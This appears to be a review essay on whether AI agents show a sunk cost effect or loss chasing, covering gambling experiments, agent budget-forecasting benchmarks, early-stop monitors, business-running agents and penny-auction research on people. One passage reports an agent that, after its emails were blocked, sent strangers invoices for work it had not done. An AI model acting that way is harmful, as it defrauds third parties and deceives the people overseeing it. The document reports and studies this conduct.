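Loss chasing and the sunk cost effect overlap when money already lost makes someone keep playing although the odds are no better than before. The sunk cost effect can also occur without a loss to chase, as when theatregoers attend more plays because they paid full price. A gambler who bets more after five losses because he believes a win is due is misjudging the odds, which isn't a sunk cost effect. He might bet just as much after watching someone else lose five times.

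Lee and colleagues varied how freely the models could set their stakes but not the size of their past losses, so the study does not measure a sunk cost effect. A test with equal prospects would compare two players who each have $70 and know the odds, one who started with $100 and lost $30 and another who started with $70. If the first player bets more or stops less often, the past loss explains the difference.

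Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, come closer to varying the loss. They gave 25 models short stories about earlier gambling results and asked how much to bet in the next slot-machine session, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The stories varied the size of the loss and whether it was still open or already settled, meaning that the money had changed hands. Imas (2016) had found that people take more risk after an open loss and less after a settled one. One explanation is that a win can still cancel an open loss in the same mental account, while settling the loss closes the account.

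The models' bets rose after large losses of both kinds. Betting more after settled losses looks more like a sunk cost effect than the human pattern does, because the money is already gone. However, a story about a large loss also describes a high-stakes gambler, and the models may have chosen the next bet to fit that description. The result also pools all 25 models, so it doesn't show how many of them behaved this way.

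### Betting by newer models

Lee and colleagues leave frontier models to future work, and no one seems to have published results from the same slot-machine test for a model released in 2026. Evidence from related studies is mixed. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gambled more often than GPT-4, and that GPT-4.1 gambled more often than either, at a rate indistinguishable from that of people. But *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that leading reasoning models come close to maximising expected value when they choose between risky options, while conversational models are less predictable. A reasoning model that maximised expected value at the slot machine would stop betting immediately.

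The nearest test on 2026 models uses football betting. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had five models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a formula for the share of one's money to bet:

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

where p is the chance of winning and r the profit per dollar staked. For Lee and colleagues' slot machine, p is 0.3 and r is 2, which gives f = −0.05, so a Kelly bettor would not play. When a bet is worth making, the formula sets the stake as a share of current money, so the stake shrinks after a loss if the odds stay the same.

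All five models lost money on average, and six of the 25 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.4 lost 8% on average and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11%, and neither went bankrupt in any run. Each had a run in which it bet less after losing, the opposite of loss chasing. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded from its results that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. It could not stop entirely because the rules required at least one bet per matchday. In another, Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% of the Kelly amount to 15% after a series of losses.

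In the benchmark's most striking bet, Kimi K2.5 staked about £114,000, or 98% of its money, on Burnley against Luton. This was not loss chasing either, since Grady and colleagues describe the bet as accidental and Kimi was ahead at the time on their scale, where every run starts with £100,000. They did not measure how stakes changed after losses across all 25 runs, so a few runs without loss chasing can't establish that newer models generally avoid it.

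## Task agents that keep spending when success is unlikely

An experimenter can state a slot machine's fixed odds in the prompt, but an agent that fixes software or manages stock has to estimate its own chance of success and the remaining cost. Like an optimistic manager, an agent that overestimates its chance of success or underestimates the remaining cost will overspend even if it ignores what it has already spent.

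*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make these estimates partway through a task. The agents underestimated the resources the remaining work would need and recognised failure late.

### Internal and external budgets

An agent's internal budget is the computation it uses, which Lin and colleagues count mainly in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Its external budget is the money, time or stock that its actions commit. An agent can deliberate at length and order nothing, which uses only its internal budget, or order $100,000 of goods in a short message, which uses mostly its external budget.

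Three of the four test environments concern the internal budget:

- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the player pushes two boxes onto targets on an 8×8 grid, within 2,500 tokens. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- **Search-R1** asks questions that may need several searches, within 3,500 tokens.
- **SWE-bench** asks the agent to fix real software problems reported on GitHub, in up to 160 turns.

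The fourth, **Warehouse**, concerns the external budget. The agent manages an electronics distributor for about five months, starting with $500,000 and no stock. It orders goods from factories, ships them and supplies five retailers. It must stay within limits on total cost, time and warehouse space. Lin and colleagues based demand on 22 weeks of sales records from a real company.

### Replaying a recorded run

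The researchers first recorded an agent working through each task without a budget limit. For every turn except the last, they then showed the same model the record up to the end of that turn, with a summary of what the agent had used so far. Each time, the model either gave a range for how much more the agent would use or answered "impossible". The researchers compared its answer with what happened in the rest of the recorded run. They asked for the forecasts separately because the tokens used to make them would otherwise have added to the task's total.

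The researchers tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 235B with little or no step-by-step reasoning. All five models now have successors.

In all 20 model-environment pairs, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They did not commonly predict failure until the last fifth of the run, when there was little left to save.

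Models that were better at the tasks were not much better at forecasting (the correlation between success rate and forecast quality was about 0.35). On Search-R1, for example, Opus 4.7 answered the most questions correctly, but its forecast ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet 4.6.

The 70% figure somewhat exaggerates the models' optimism because it covers only runs that failed. Suppose 100 runs each have a 75% chance of success at the halfway point. An ideal forecaster would predict success for all of them, including the 25 or so that will fail.

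Hindsight can't explain the worst results, however. Qwen3 solved only 7% of its Sokoban puzzles, so a forecaster that always answered "impossible" would have been right about 93% of its runs. Yet in 86 of its 119 failed runs, Qwen3 never once gave that answer. The table shows how many failed runs each model flagged as impossible at any point:

| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
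|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 31 | 9 of 56 | 7 of 18 | 45 of 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 37 | 29 of 62 | 8 of 20 | 64 of 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 59 | 53 of 78 | 12 of 20 | 58 of 64 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0 of 41 | 48 of 83 | 12 of 27 | 64 of 64 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40 of 83 | 33 of 119 | 5 of 40 | 62 of 64 |

Outside Warehouse, the models never flagged two-thirds of the failed runs. Some of the counts are low because the models had few chances to flag a run. Many Search-R1 runs lasted only one or two turns, and on SWE-bench the researchers asked for forecasts at only a sample of turns.

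The Warehouse results are hard to compare with the others because that task has no natural point of failure. After the runs finished, the researchers gave each one a cash target and resource limits, chosen so that half of the runs would miss them. The models were therefore judging whether a run would meet a target that the agent had not been pursuing.

### Why this does not prove a sunk cost effect

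An agent that keeps spending tokens on a failing run is escalating its commitment in the broad sense. But BAGEN can't show that past spending is the cause, because it never compares two situations with the same prospects and different past spending. Every prompt includes the amount the agent has used so far, but as that amount rises with each turn, the state of the task also changes, more evidence arrives and less of the budget remains.

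The timing of the alarms doesn't point to a sunk cost effect either. If past spending made the models more optimistic, one would expect them to be most optimistic near the end of a run, but they were least optimistic then. A sunk cost effect could still exist if the growing evidence of failure outweighed it.

The models also predicted only whether they could still finish within the budget, not whether they would continue. These can differ, because a manager may fund a project they expect to fail, or drop one they expect to succeed because another is better.

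Sokoban would suit a direct test, because the grid shows everything about the puzzle that matters for the remaining moves. A researcher could take a half-finished puzzle from which earlier runs succeeded half the time, and give it to two groups of agents with the same record of moves and the same number of tokens left. Only the price of the earlier tokens would differ:

- Low past cost: "The work so far cost the client $0.50, which is not refundable."
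- High past cost: "The work so far cost the client $50, which is not refundable, because of a temporary price increase that has now ended."

In both groups, the remaining work would cost $1 and have a 0.5 chance of earning $4, so continuing would be worth an average of 0.5 × $4 − $1 = $1. The agent could instead take another job that earns a guaranteed $1. If agents continued more often when the past cost was high, that would be a sunk cost effect. Changing the price is better than changing the number of tokens used, because high token use would suggest that the puzzle is hard.

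The researcher could also ask separate copies of the agents to estimate their chance of success. If the estimates were higher after the $50 had been spent, past spending would have increased optimism, as it may have done in the story of the radar-blank plane. If the estimates were the same but more agents continued after the $50 had been spent, past spending would have affected the decision in some other way.

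### Stopping at the first forecast of failure

Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this rule would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results differ greatly between environments:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | False alarms, all five models |
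|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 545 |

Warehouse had the largest savings and 97% of the false alarms. Each Warehouse run had ten forecasts, so GPT-5.2's 176 false alarms there must have come from at least 18 runs. The rule would therefore have stopped at least 18 (28%) of the 64 runs that met their targets.

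The paper reports much lower false-alarm rates, from 2.2% to 6.6% across all environments. It defines them as shares of the forecasts made during successful runs, but the denominators appear to include forecasts from failed runs too. For Qwen3 on Sokoban, the denominator is 1,038 forecasts, although the model solved only about nine puzzles and its runs averaged 11 turns.

The result on SWE-bench is the most encouraging, because the rule saved tokens there without any false alarms. But asking the model for a forecast at every turn, instead of at a sample of turns, would give it more chances to raise a false alarm. The savings also exclude the tokens used for the forecasts, each of which requires the model to reread the record.

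Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, fails at 30 and spends $2 on each failure. If the rule cuts that $60 by 40%, it saves $24. If it also stops three runs that would have succeeded, it is worthwhile only when a success is worth less than about $8. A company whose agent fixes costly software faults might sensibly let many runs continue even when they are unlikely to succeed.

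Training can improve the forecasts. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 794 examples raised its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at judging whether it could still solve a Sokoban puzzle. When the model was trained with reinforcement learning without being fine-tuned first, it always answered "impossible". The skill transferred poorly, and models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

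### Detecting failure from internal activations

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than asking the model for a forecast. They trained simple statistical classifiers, called probes, on runs with known outcomes. A monitor uses the probes to check the agent after each of the first six rounds and stops the run if the predicted risk of failure is too high. The user chooses how many of the otherwise successful runs must pass all six checks.

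The researchers tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on a crafting game and a simulated online shop. When the monitor had to let 90% of successful runs finish, it saved 25% to 60% of all generated tokens. At 95%, it saved 14% to 45%. These percentages are not comparable with BAGEN's, which count only the tokens spent on failed runs. Stopping runs that would have succeeded also lowers the agent's success rate. If an agent normally succeeds half the time, stopping 10% of its successful runs lowers that rate from 50% to 45%.

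The probes could often tell failing runs from successful ones very early. For Qwen2.5 7B in the crafting game, the probe gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 86% of the time after one round. At that stage, simple measures of visible behaviour, such as error messages and the length of the record, were barely better than chance. For Qwen3 1.7B in the shop, a monitor that had to let 95% of successful runs finish saved 42% of tokens when it used activations and 10% when it used visible behaviour.

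The probes learned from hundreds of labelled runs that the agents had never seen, and after one round the probes may mostly have been detecting hard tasks. Their results therefore don't mean that the agents recognised their own failure and carried on anyway.

Showing that the monitor rarely stops good runs takes a lot of data. If it stops none of the n successful runs in a new sample, the user can be 95% confident that it lets at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of successful runs finish. To show at this confidence level that it lets at least 95% finish, the user needs at least 59 successful runs, and for 99% the user needs at least 299. Ruan and colleagues also worked only from recorded runs and did not measure savings in time or money.

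### An explicit option to quit

Agents might also stop more readily if they are told that they may. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, such as transferring money or granting access to a house. The user's instructions were harmless but left out important details. One prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. A stricter one required it to quit if it lacked information or could not rule out negative consequences.

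Simply giving the agents permission to quit often had little effect. GPT-5 quit 0.7% of tasks with the first prompt and 11.8% with the second, while Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% of tasks with the first and 72% with the second. Llama 3.3 70B hardly ever quit with either. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety scores rose by 0.17 with the first prompt and 0.40 with the second, and helpfulness barely changed. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the first prompt's weak effect to a "compulsion to act".

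That tendency could also keep an agent working on a hopeless task, but the experiment measured the risk of harm, not wasted spending. In many of the tasks, the agent was supposed to stop at the start and ask a question, before it had invested much. A comparable instruction about spending might be to stop when the chance of success falls below 10%. To follow it, the agent would need to make the kind of forecast that the BAGEN models made poorly.

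### Why outside decision models raised costs

A separate model could decide when an agent should stop. Vats (2026) tested this in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* with an agent that used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to complete command-line tasks. The system consulted a controller at certain points, such as after repeated errors or when the agent reported that it had finished. The controller could let the agent continue, abandon the run, or tell the agent to investigate, try another approach, or verify its work.

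One controller was Jev 1.13, a cheap model that chooses from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. Vats compared it with fixed rules, with the small language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and with a placebo that chose at random, as often as Jev had chosen each option in earlier runs. Each arrangement made 63 attempts, three at each of 21 tasks:

| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify per attempt |
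|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | none |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |
| Jev 1.13 | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |

In a task-by-task comparison, Jev raised the cost by an average of 19% without changing the pass rate. The differences in pass rates between the controllers are too small to be meaningful with so few tasks.

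Jev failed partly because it made the agent check work that was already correct. Vats had Jev score 53 finish requests from runs without a controller. Jev gave 29 of them less than a 50% chance of being complete, and those 29 included six of the seven wrong answers, so it ranked the requests well. But most of the 29 were correct, and checking those 23 would have wasted money. A lower threshold would have led to fewer checks, as Vats suggests.

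The verification requests account for only part of the extra cost, since about $0.011 of the additional $0.029 per attempt came after the first such request. Jev also told agents to investigate or recover in 30 of 92 decisions about their progress, which may have made the runs longer.

The controllers missed their largest saving by never abandoning hopeless runs. None abandoned a run in any of the 315 trials, even though 10 of the 17 failures without a controller ended when the agent ran out of time or money. All 15 attempts at one especially hard task ran until they reached a limit. Vats's safeguards allowed a controller to abandon a run only after it had used 40% of its permitted steps and shown signs of trouble, but they never blocked an attempt to abandon one. Jev's probabilities for abandoning were also barely better than chance at identifying runs that would fail, so stopping more readily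 might also have ended runs that would have succeeded.

The early-stop rule in BAGEN and the activation monitor avoid one of these problems because they end the run automatically once a forecast crosses a threshold, whereas Jev's forecasts mostly led to more work. The controllers also saw how much the agent had already spent, but Vats did not vary that amount, so it is unclear from the trials whether it made the controllers less likely to stop.

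### Spending limits and shared budgets

The simplest safeguard is a spending limit set in advance, like an investor's stop-loss order. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets in real use. Typically, an agent keeps repeating an action that costs a few cents, and without a limit on the total, the bill can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan selected only cases with overruns, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. An overrun also isn't necessarily a sunk-cost error, because a program that automatically repeats a failed request may never make a decision that past spending could influence.

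An agent with a total spending limit still has to decide how to divide it between tasks. *R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time with one shared budget. It also ran each problem separately to estimate which of the six the model could have solved within the same total budget.

When agents had only 20% of the resources they would normally use, the most common reason that four of the six main models missed solvable problems was that they had spent the budget on other problems. This caused 95% of the misses for the model Hy-3 and 59% for Claude Opus 4.8. A sunk cost effect could explain overspending on a hard problem, but so could working through the list in order. When models answered without tools, they spent a disproportionate share of a tight budget on whichever problem came first, although the order was random.

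When given 80% of their normal resources, four of the six models most often erred by stopping after partial progress. A general instruction to give up sooner would make this worse. The researchers also tried requiring agents to look at every problem before taking a second action on any. With the tight budget, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average on programming problems from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six, but it lowered Hy-3's average on abstract reasoning from 1.22 to 0.48.

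### Agents that run businesses

Running a business gives an agent many chances to put more money into a failing plan. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, starting with ¥100,000. Each model completed five runs. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1.43 million, but 10 of the 90 runs across all models ended in bankruptcy.

Agents usually went bankrupt because of unsold stock. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops with goods in January, failed to sell enough of them and was bankrupt by May. Poor cash management also contributed. Customers' payments took at least nine days to become available, and two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any of these payments had become available. Across all runs, the bank account was overdrawn on 177 mornings. On 66 of those mornings, the agent had enough money in its sales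 platform account to cover the shortfall but had not transferred it.

Agents also returned to suppliers who had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier more than once. These repeat purchases may not be escalation, because the simulation never showed agents which supplier had sent a defective batch, and they may not have connected the loss with the supplier.

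Other agents did too little. In one case from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), GPT-5.4 examined a simulated company's position at the start, relied on that information for more than two years and took no action before the cash ran out. Qwen3.5 397B made an optimistic plan and delayed raising money until the company's cash was almost gone. It had never checked the plan against the company's records, though the delay might look like a refusal to abandon a failing plan. *MerchantBench* (2026) describes an agent that stopped filling empty product slots with 83 days left because it had the wrong end date.

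Experiments with real money have produced losses, but little clear escalation. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that received $300 each and ran for 72 hours without earning anything. They spent about $360 on transactions, a sixth of their combined capital, while the computation cost around $2,800. Almost all were inactive most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. When email providers blocked messages from the agent running on Qwen 3.8, it switched to a harmful new plan instead of persisting with the old one, and sent strangers invoices for work it had not done.

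An earlier trial is a closer example of persistence. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent spent much of a day looking for a way to promote an app. It gained five users but no revenue, and its cash fell from $350 to $250.50. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

The newest models also lost money in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which agents start real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money within 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, and made no sales. Stopping with most of the capital unspent is the opposite of escalation, though 77 hours is a short time to discover that a business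 is failing.

Losses do not always continue in longer trials. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in the second phase of Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran small shops in the company's offices. Anthropic changed the agent's tools and organisation throughout the phase, so it is unclear whether the agent itself became better at abandoning bad investments.

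*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Gemini agent running a café in Stockholm spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget in about a month, while the café made $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went to setting up the café, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish required. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, which ran the experiment, suggested that the agent forgot what it had ordered once the orders fell outside the text it could read. If so, the agent can't have made those purchases to justify its earlier spending, and a reliable list of past orders might have prevented some of them.

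## Pay-per-bid auctions and automated bidding

In a penny auction, every bid carries a small nonrefundable fee, and the last person to bid wins the prize. A bidder therefore knows exactly what the next step costs, whereas a task agent has to guess both its chance of success and its remaining cost. Bidders also face much the same decision repeatedly as their past spending grows. Some sites let people delegate the bidding to a program, so researchers can study how delegation influences the sunk cost effect.

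### What a bid is worth

A countdown clock runs during the auction. Each bid makes the bidder the leader, adds a few seconds to the clock and raises the price by a fixed step, often one cent. When the clock reaches zero, the leader buys the item at the current price, and the other bidders get nothing for the fees they paid to bid.

Let c be the fee, v the value of the item, P the price the winner would pay, and h the chance that nobody bids again. A bid breaks even when

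h × (v − P) = c, or h = c / (v − P)

Suppose the fee is $0.75 per bid and the item is worth $90. At a price of $15, winning is worth $75 net, so a bid breaks even if it has a 0.75/75 = 1% chance of winning. At a price of $60, winning is worth $30 net, and the break-even chance rises to 2.5%.

The formula does not include past fees, so someone who has placed 80 bids and spent $60 needs the same 1% chance of winning to justify another bid as someone who has just arrived.

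*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) shows that if bidders care only about their expected winnings, an auction that gets past its first bids should stay at this break-even point. With a net value of $75 and 16 bidders, each of the 15 who are not leading would have about a 26% chance of bidding, leaving a 1% chance that none does. If the price never rose, such an auction would last 100 bids on average and earn the site 100 × $0.75 = $75, the value of the prize.

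### What bidders paid on Swoopo

Augenblick collected data on 166,000 auctions that Swoopo, then the largest penny auction site, ran between 2005 and 2009. He valued each item at its Amazon price, or at Swoopo's own listed value if Amazon did not sell it. On average, bidders together paid 51% more than the item was worth. Swoopo made an average profit of about $159 per auction, although it lost money on slightly more than half of them. Mistakes about an item's value can't explain all of this overpayment, because in more than 2,000 auctions for cash, bidders paid an average of 204% of the sum on offer.

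Overpayment alone is weak evidence of a sunk cost effect. People who enjoy winning, like long shots or underestimate the number of rivals would also overpay. But they would do so from the start, while a sunk cost effect should grow as people spend more. Augenblick represents the effect by adding a share of past spending to the value a bidder sees in the prize:

perceived value = v + θ × (fees already spent)

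If θ is 0.5, someone who has spent $60 treats a net value of $75 as if it were $105, and will bid when the chance of winning is as low as 0.71%, instead of requiring at least 1%.

Most of the auctions fit this pattern. In the early stages, they ended about as often as the break-even formula predicts, and then less and less often. Late in an auction, a 75-cent bid had an expected return of only 18 to 24 cents. The exception was auctions with one-cent price steps, about 7% of those he analysed. These ended less often than predicted from the beginning, which sunk costs can't explain.

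Platt and colleagues (2013) found that a taste for risk, with some flexibility in how much people value each item, could explain when Swoopo's auctions ended. Augenblick also found signs of risk-seeking and enjoyment of winning, but his estimate of the sunk cost effect changed little when he allowed for risk-seeking.

### Separating sunk costs from selection

Late bids could also look worse because of who is still bidding. Suppose half of all auctions attract ordinary bidders and have a 1% chance of ending after each bid, while the other half attract eager bidders and have a 0.5% chance. At the start, the average chance of ending is 0.75%. After 200 bids, 73% of the surviving auctions have eager bidders, and the average has fallen to 0.63%. The data look as if bidders became more persistent, even though nobody changed their behaviour.

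To deal with this, Augenblick used detailed records of 13 million bids by 129,000 people. For each bid, he checked whether the person then left the auction. Because most people took part in several auctions, he could compare the same person's behaviour after different amounts of spending. The table shows how much the chance of leaving falls, in percentage points, when a person's past fees double and when the net value of the prize doubles:

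| Comparison | Past fees double | Net value doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Between people and within them | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Within the same person | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Within the same person, hand bidding only | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Comparing bidders with themselves rather than with each other removes more than a third of the apparent effect, so selection accounts for part of it. After this adjustment, doubling the fees a bidder has already paid has about 95% of the effect of doubling the value of the prize. The ratio falls to 50% in auctions where people had to place every bid by hand.

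The 50% figure is probably the better guide to human decisions. In most auctions, people could use Swoopo's BidButler, which placed bids for them within a range they had set. If a person set it to place 100 bids, it would keep bidding as the fees mounted. This would count as persistence in the data even if the person never made a second decision.

Augenblick acknowledges a remaining weakness, which is that he did not assign the past fees at random. The same person might want a camera badly one week and hardly at all the next, and would both spend more and be slower to leave in the first week. A general urge to bid is a less likely explanation, because fees from other recent auctions had at most about 5% of the effect of fees from the current one. Augenblick suggests a cleaner experiment in which the site would reject some bids at random, or set the fee at random after a person had bid.

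Experience seems to reduce the sunk-cost effect, which was strongest among new bidders and almost zero among those who had placed 30,000 bids or more. New bidders could expect to lose about 60 cents on every 75-cent bid, while the most experienced made a small profit. Augenblick suggests that penny auction sites stay profitable by continually attracting new bidders.

He also reviews other field studies of sunk costs, which have mixed results. Ho and colleagues (2014) found that Singaporeans who had paid more for the licence to buy a car drove it more. Ashraf and colleagues (2010) gave surprise discounts to randomly chosen Zambian buyers of a chemical for cleaning drinking water, and found that the discounts did not affect how much of it they used.

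### Limits that bidders set for themselves

Penny auctions resemble the dollar auction, a game that the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder also pays their bid. Suppose Anna has bid $0.95 and Ben has bid $1.00. If Anna stops, she pays $0.95 and gets nothing. If she bids $1.05, she risks only 10 cents more for a chance at the dollar, which is worth doing if Ben is more than 10% likely to give up. Ben then faces a similar choice. Each bid can be sensible even though together they will soon owe far more than a dollar, so a bid above a dollar does not prove a sunk cost effect.

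Bids can far exceed the value of the prize. A $20 bill once sold for $2,000 in a class of about 70 executive MBA students, although the bidders did not have to pay the full amount.

In *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, Hafenbrädl and Woike tested ways to prevent this kind of bidding in three experiments with 1,229 participants. Without an intervention, most people, including experienced managers, bid more than €10 for €10. Participants overbid less if they had already played the same game or a structurally similar one, or if they had learned what happened to other players. Experience of a competition without the escalating costs did not help.

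Setting a personal limit in advance did not work either, although it had reduced escalation in less competitive settings. Hafenbrädl and Woike attribute the failure to a gap between "cold" and "hot" states of mind. People who calmly choose a limit can't anticipate how much they will want to win once the bidding starts, and then they ignore the limit. If that is right, it might help to have a program enforce the limit, because excitement doesn't affect how a program bids.

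### A program that bids for its owner

*Beating Irrationality* (Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman, 2015) used data from about 7,000 pay-per-bid auctions (also called penny auctions) to study people who used an automated bidding program. Participants could switch at any time from bidding by hand to the program, which placed a predetermined number of bids. These are apparently the auctions the researchers had analysed in *To Bid or Not to Bid Aggressively* (2013). A German site ran those auctions between August 2009 and May 2010, and more than 87,000 people took part, paying €0.50 per bid.

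Herrmann and colleagues looked for the sunk cost effect in the participants' own next decision, not in the program's bids. The decision was about what *On Consumer Purchasing Behavior in Electronic Markets* (Herrmann, 2014) describes as an impulse purchase. It probably involved the site's buy-it-now option, which in many of the auctions let participants buy the item directly for its suggested retail price minus the fees they had spent on bids.

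Buying the item at its suggested price, minus the fees already spent on bids, makes sense only if the remaining price is lower than the price elsewhere. Suppose a coffee machine has a suggested price of €200 and another shop sells it for €170. A participant who has spent €20 on bids would pay the auction site a further €180, so they should go to the other shop. One who has spent €50 would pay only €150 more, so they should buy it from the auction site. The fees are not entirely sunk, because a participant who buys the item gets them back as a discount. The time and effort spent on bidding can't be recovered either way.

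Herrmann and colleagues were interested in "behavioural investment", meaning a person's time, effort and emotional attachment, as distinct from money. Participants who had made a larger behavioural investment were more likely to make the irrational choice. Delegating the bidding to a program cut the likelihood of the sunk cost effect in the later decision by more than 50%. The researchers attribute this to the smaller behavioural investment of people who delegated.

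That is a relative reduction, so if the effect led 10 in 100 people who bid by hand to make a bad purchase, it would lead fewer than 5 in 100 people who delegated to do so. Attributing the difference to time and effort also requires comparing people who have spent similar fees, because the fees determine how good the buy-it-now offer is.

If delegation improved the later decision, it probably did so by keeping the person out of the bidding, because the program does not seem to have bid more skilfully than people. In the basic analysis of the 2013 paper, spending an extra 1% of the item's retail price on bids raised the odds of winning by 1.4% when the program placed the bids and by 3.8% when people placed them by hand in the last three seconds of the countdown. The gap was narrower in comparisons of auctions for the same product.

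### Do time, effort and emotion count as an investment?

The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Herrmann cites several experiments that found a sunk cost effect for time or effort, one that failed to replicate such a result (Otto, 2010), and one that found no effect for time (Soman, 2001). Direct replications with mental effort have also failed.

A losing bidder in an ordinary eBay auction pays nothing, so the main things a bidder can sink are time, attention and attachment to the item. *Nonstandard bidder behavior in real-world auctions* (Schneider, 2016) reports a field experiment in which the starting price had no effect on how much bidders were willing to pay, even though a low one could draw people in early and make them feel committed. Schneider concluded that there is little evidence that escalation of commitment matters in these auctions. Bidding on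 eBay may take too little effort to produce a noticeable sunk-cost effect, whereas a penny auction can keep someone at the screen placing bid after bid.

In a laboratory experiment for *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal and Bidding Behavior*, Teubner, Adam and Riordan measured participants' heart rate and skin conductance while they bid in auctions. Participants who knew that their opponents were computers were calmer overall and reacted less strongly to winning or losing. Among those who faced human opponents, participants with higher arousal bid less. All participants placed their own bids, so the experiment did not test delegation.

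### Who chose to delegate

Participants on the German site chose whether to use the program, so it is hard to know how much of the 50% reduction the program caused. People who were excited about an item may have preferred to bid by hand, while those who cared less used the program. Experienced bidders may also have used the program more often, and in Augenblick's data they were less prone to the sunk cost effect. Either difference would make the program look more effective than it was.

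Comparing the same person's auctions with and without the program would remove the influence of lasting traits, such as patience. The 2013 paper uses this approach to compare strategies for bidding by hand. The approach would not control for how much the person wanted each item, which could affect both the choice to delegate and the later purchase.

Delegation might also reduce bad purchases without weakening the sunk cost effect. Someone who has left the bidding to a program may not be at the screen when the auction ends, and so may never consider the buy-it-now offer. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know that people in both groups had seen the offer and decided whether to accept it.

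A randomised trial could solve the selection problem. The site would offer the program to a random half of its participants and compare the two halves, including people who were offered the program but didn't use it. Suppose 12% of people without the offer made a bad purchase, compared with 10% of people with it, and 40% of those offered the program used it. If the offer affected only the people who used the program, delegation would have lowered their rate of bad purchases by 2/0.4 = 5 percentage points.

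A second trial could test the role of effort. The program would bid for everyone, but half of the participants would have to approve each bid within a few seconds. As long as they approved every bid, both groups would spend the same amount of money and have the same chance of winning, but only the approving group would have put in effort. If that group made more bad purchases afterwards, effort would be the likely cause.

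An auction site might be reluctant to run either trial. Herrmann points out that bidders who fall for the sunk cost effect can be profitable in the short term, so a site has to weigh that income against the satisfaction of customers who want a bidding program.

### A language model in place of the fixed program

The program on the German site could not show a sunk cost effect of its own, because it placed the number of bids its owner had chosen and then stopped, regardless of how much those bids had cost. Only the owner could extend the bidding, by starting the program again.

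A language-model agent could work in the same way if its instructions set a fixed number of bids and the software enforced it. The results of Herrmann and colleagues would then be fairly relevant, because the person would be just as uninvolved. But if the agent could decide before each bid whether to continue, with a record of all the fees in its context, past spending could distort its decisions too. The slot-machine experiments are a reason for caution, since Llama went bankrupt much more often when it could choose a new stake every round than when it had to choose once.

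A penny auction would suit the same kind of test as the route-planning scenario, because the break-even point is easy to calculate. The agent would bid against computer players set up so that each bid has a known chance of winning. If each bid costs $0.75 and the prize has a net value of $75, the agent should start bidding when the chance of winning reaches 1%, whether its owner has already spent $3 or $60.

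The owner's next decision needs a separate test because it may not follow the agent's behavior. After the auction, the researcher could offer owners the item for slightly more than another shop charges, with no discount for past fees, and compare those who had delegated the bidding with those who had bid by hand. An owner who had put no effort into the bidding might turn the offer down even if the agent had wasted a lot of money. An owner whose agent had stopped at the right moment might still be annoyed enough about the lost fees to buy the item.

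## AI advice to people who have already paid

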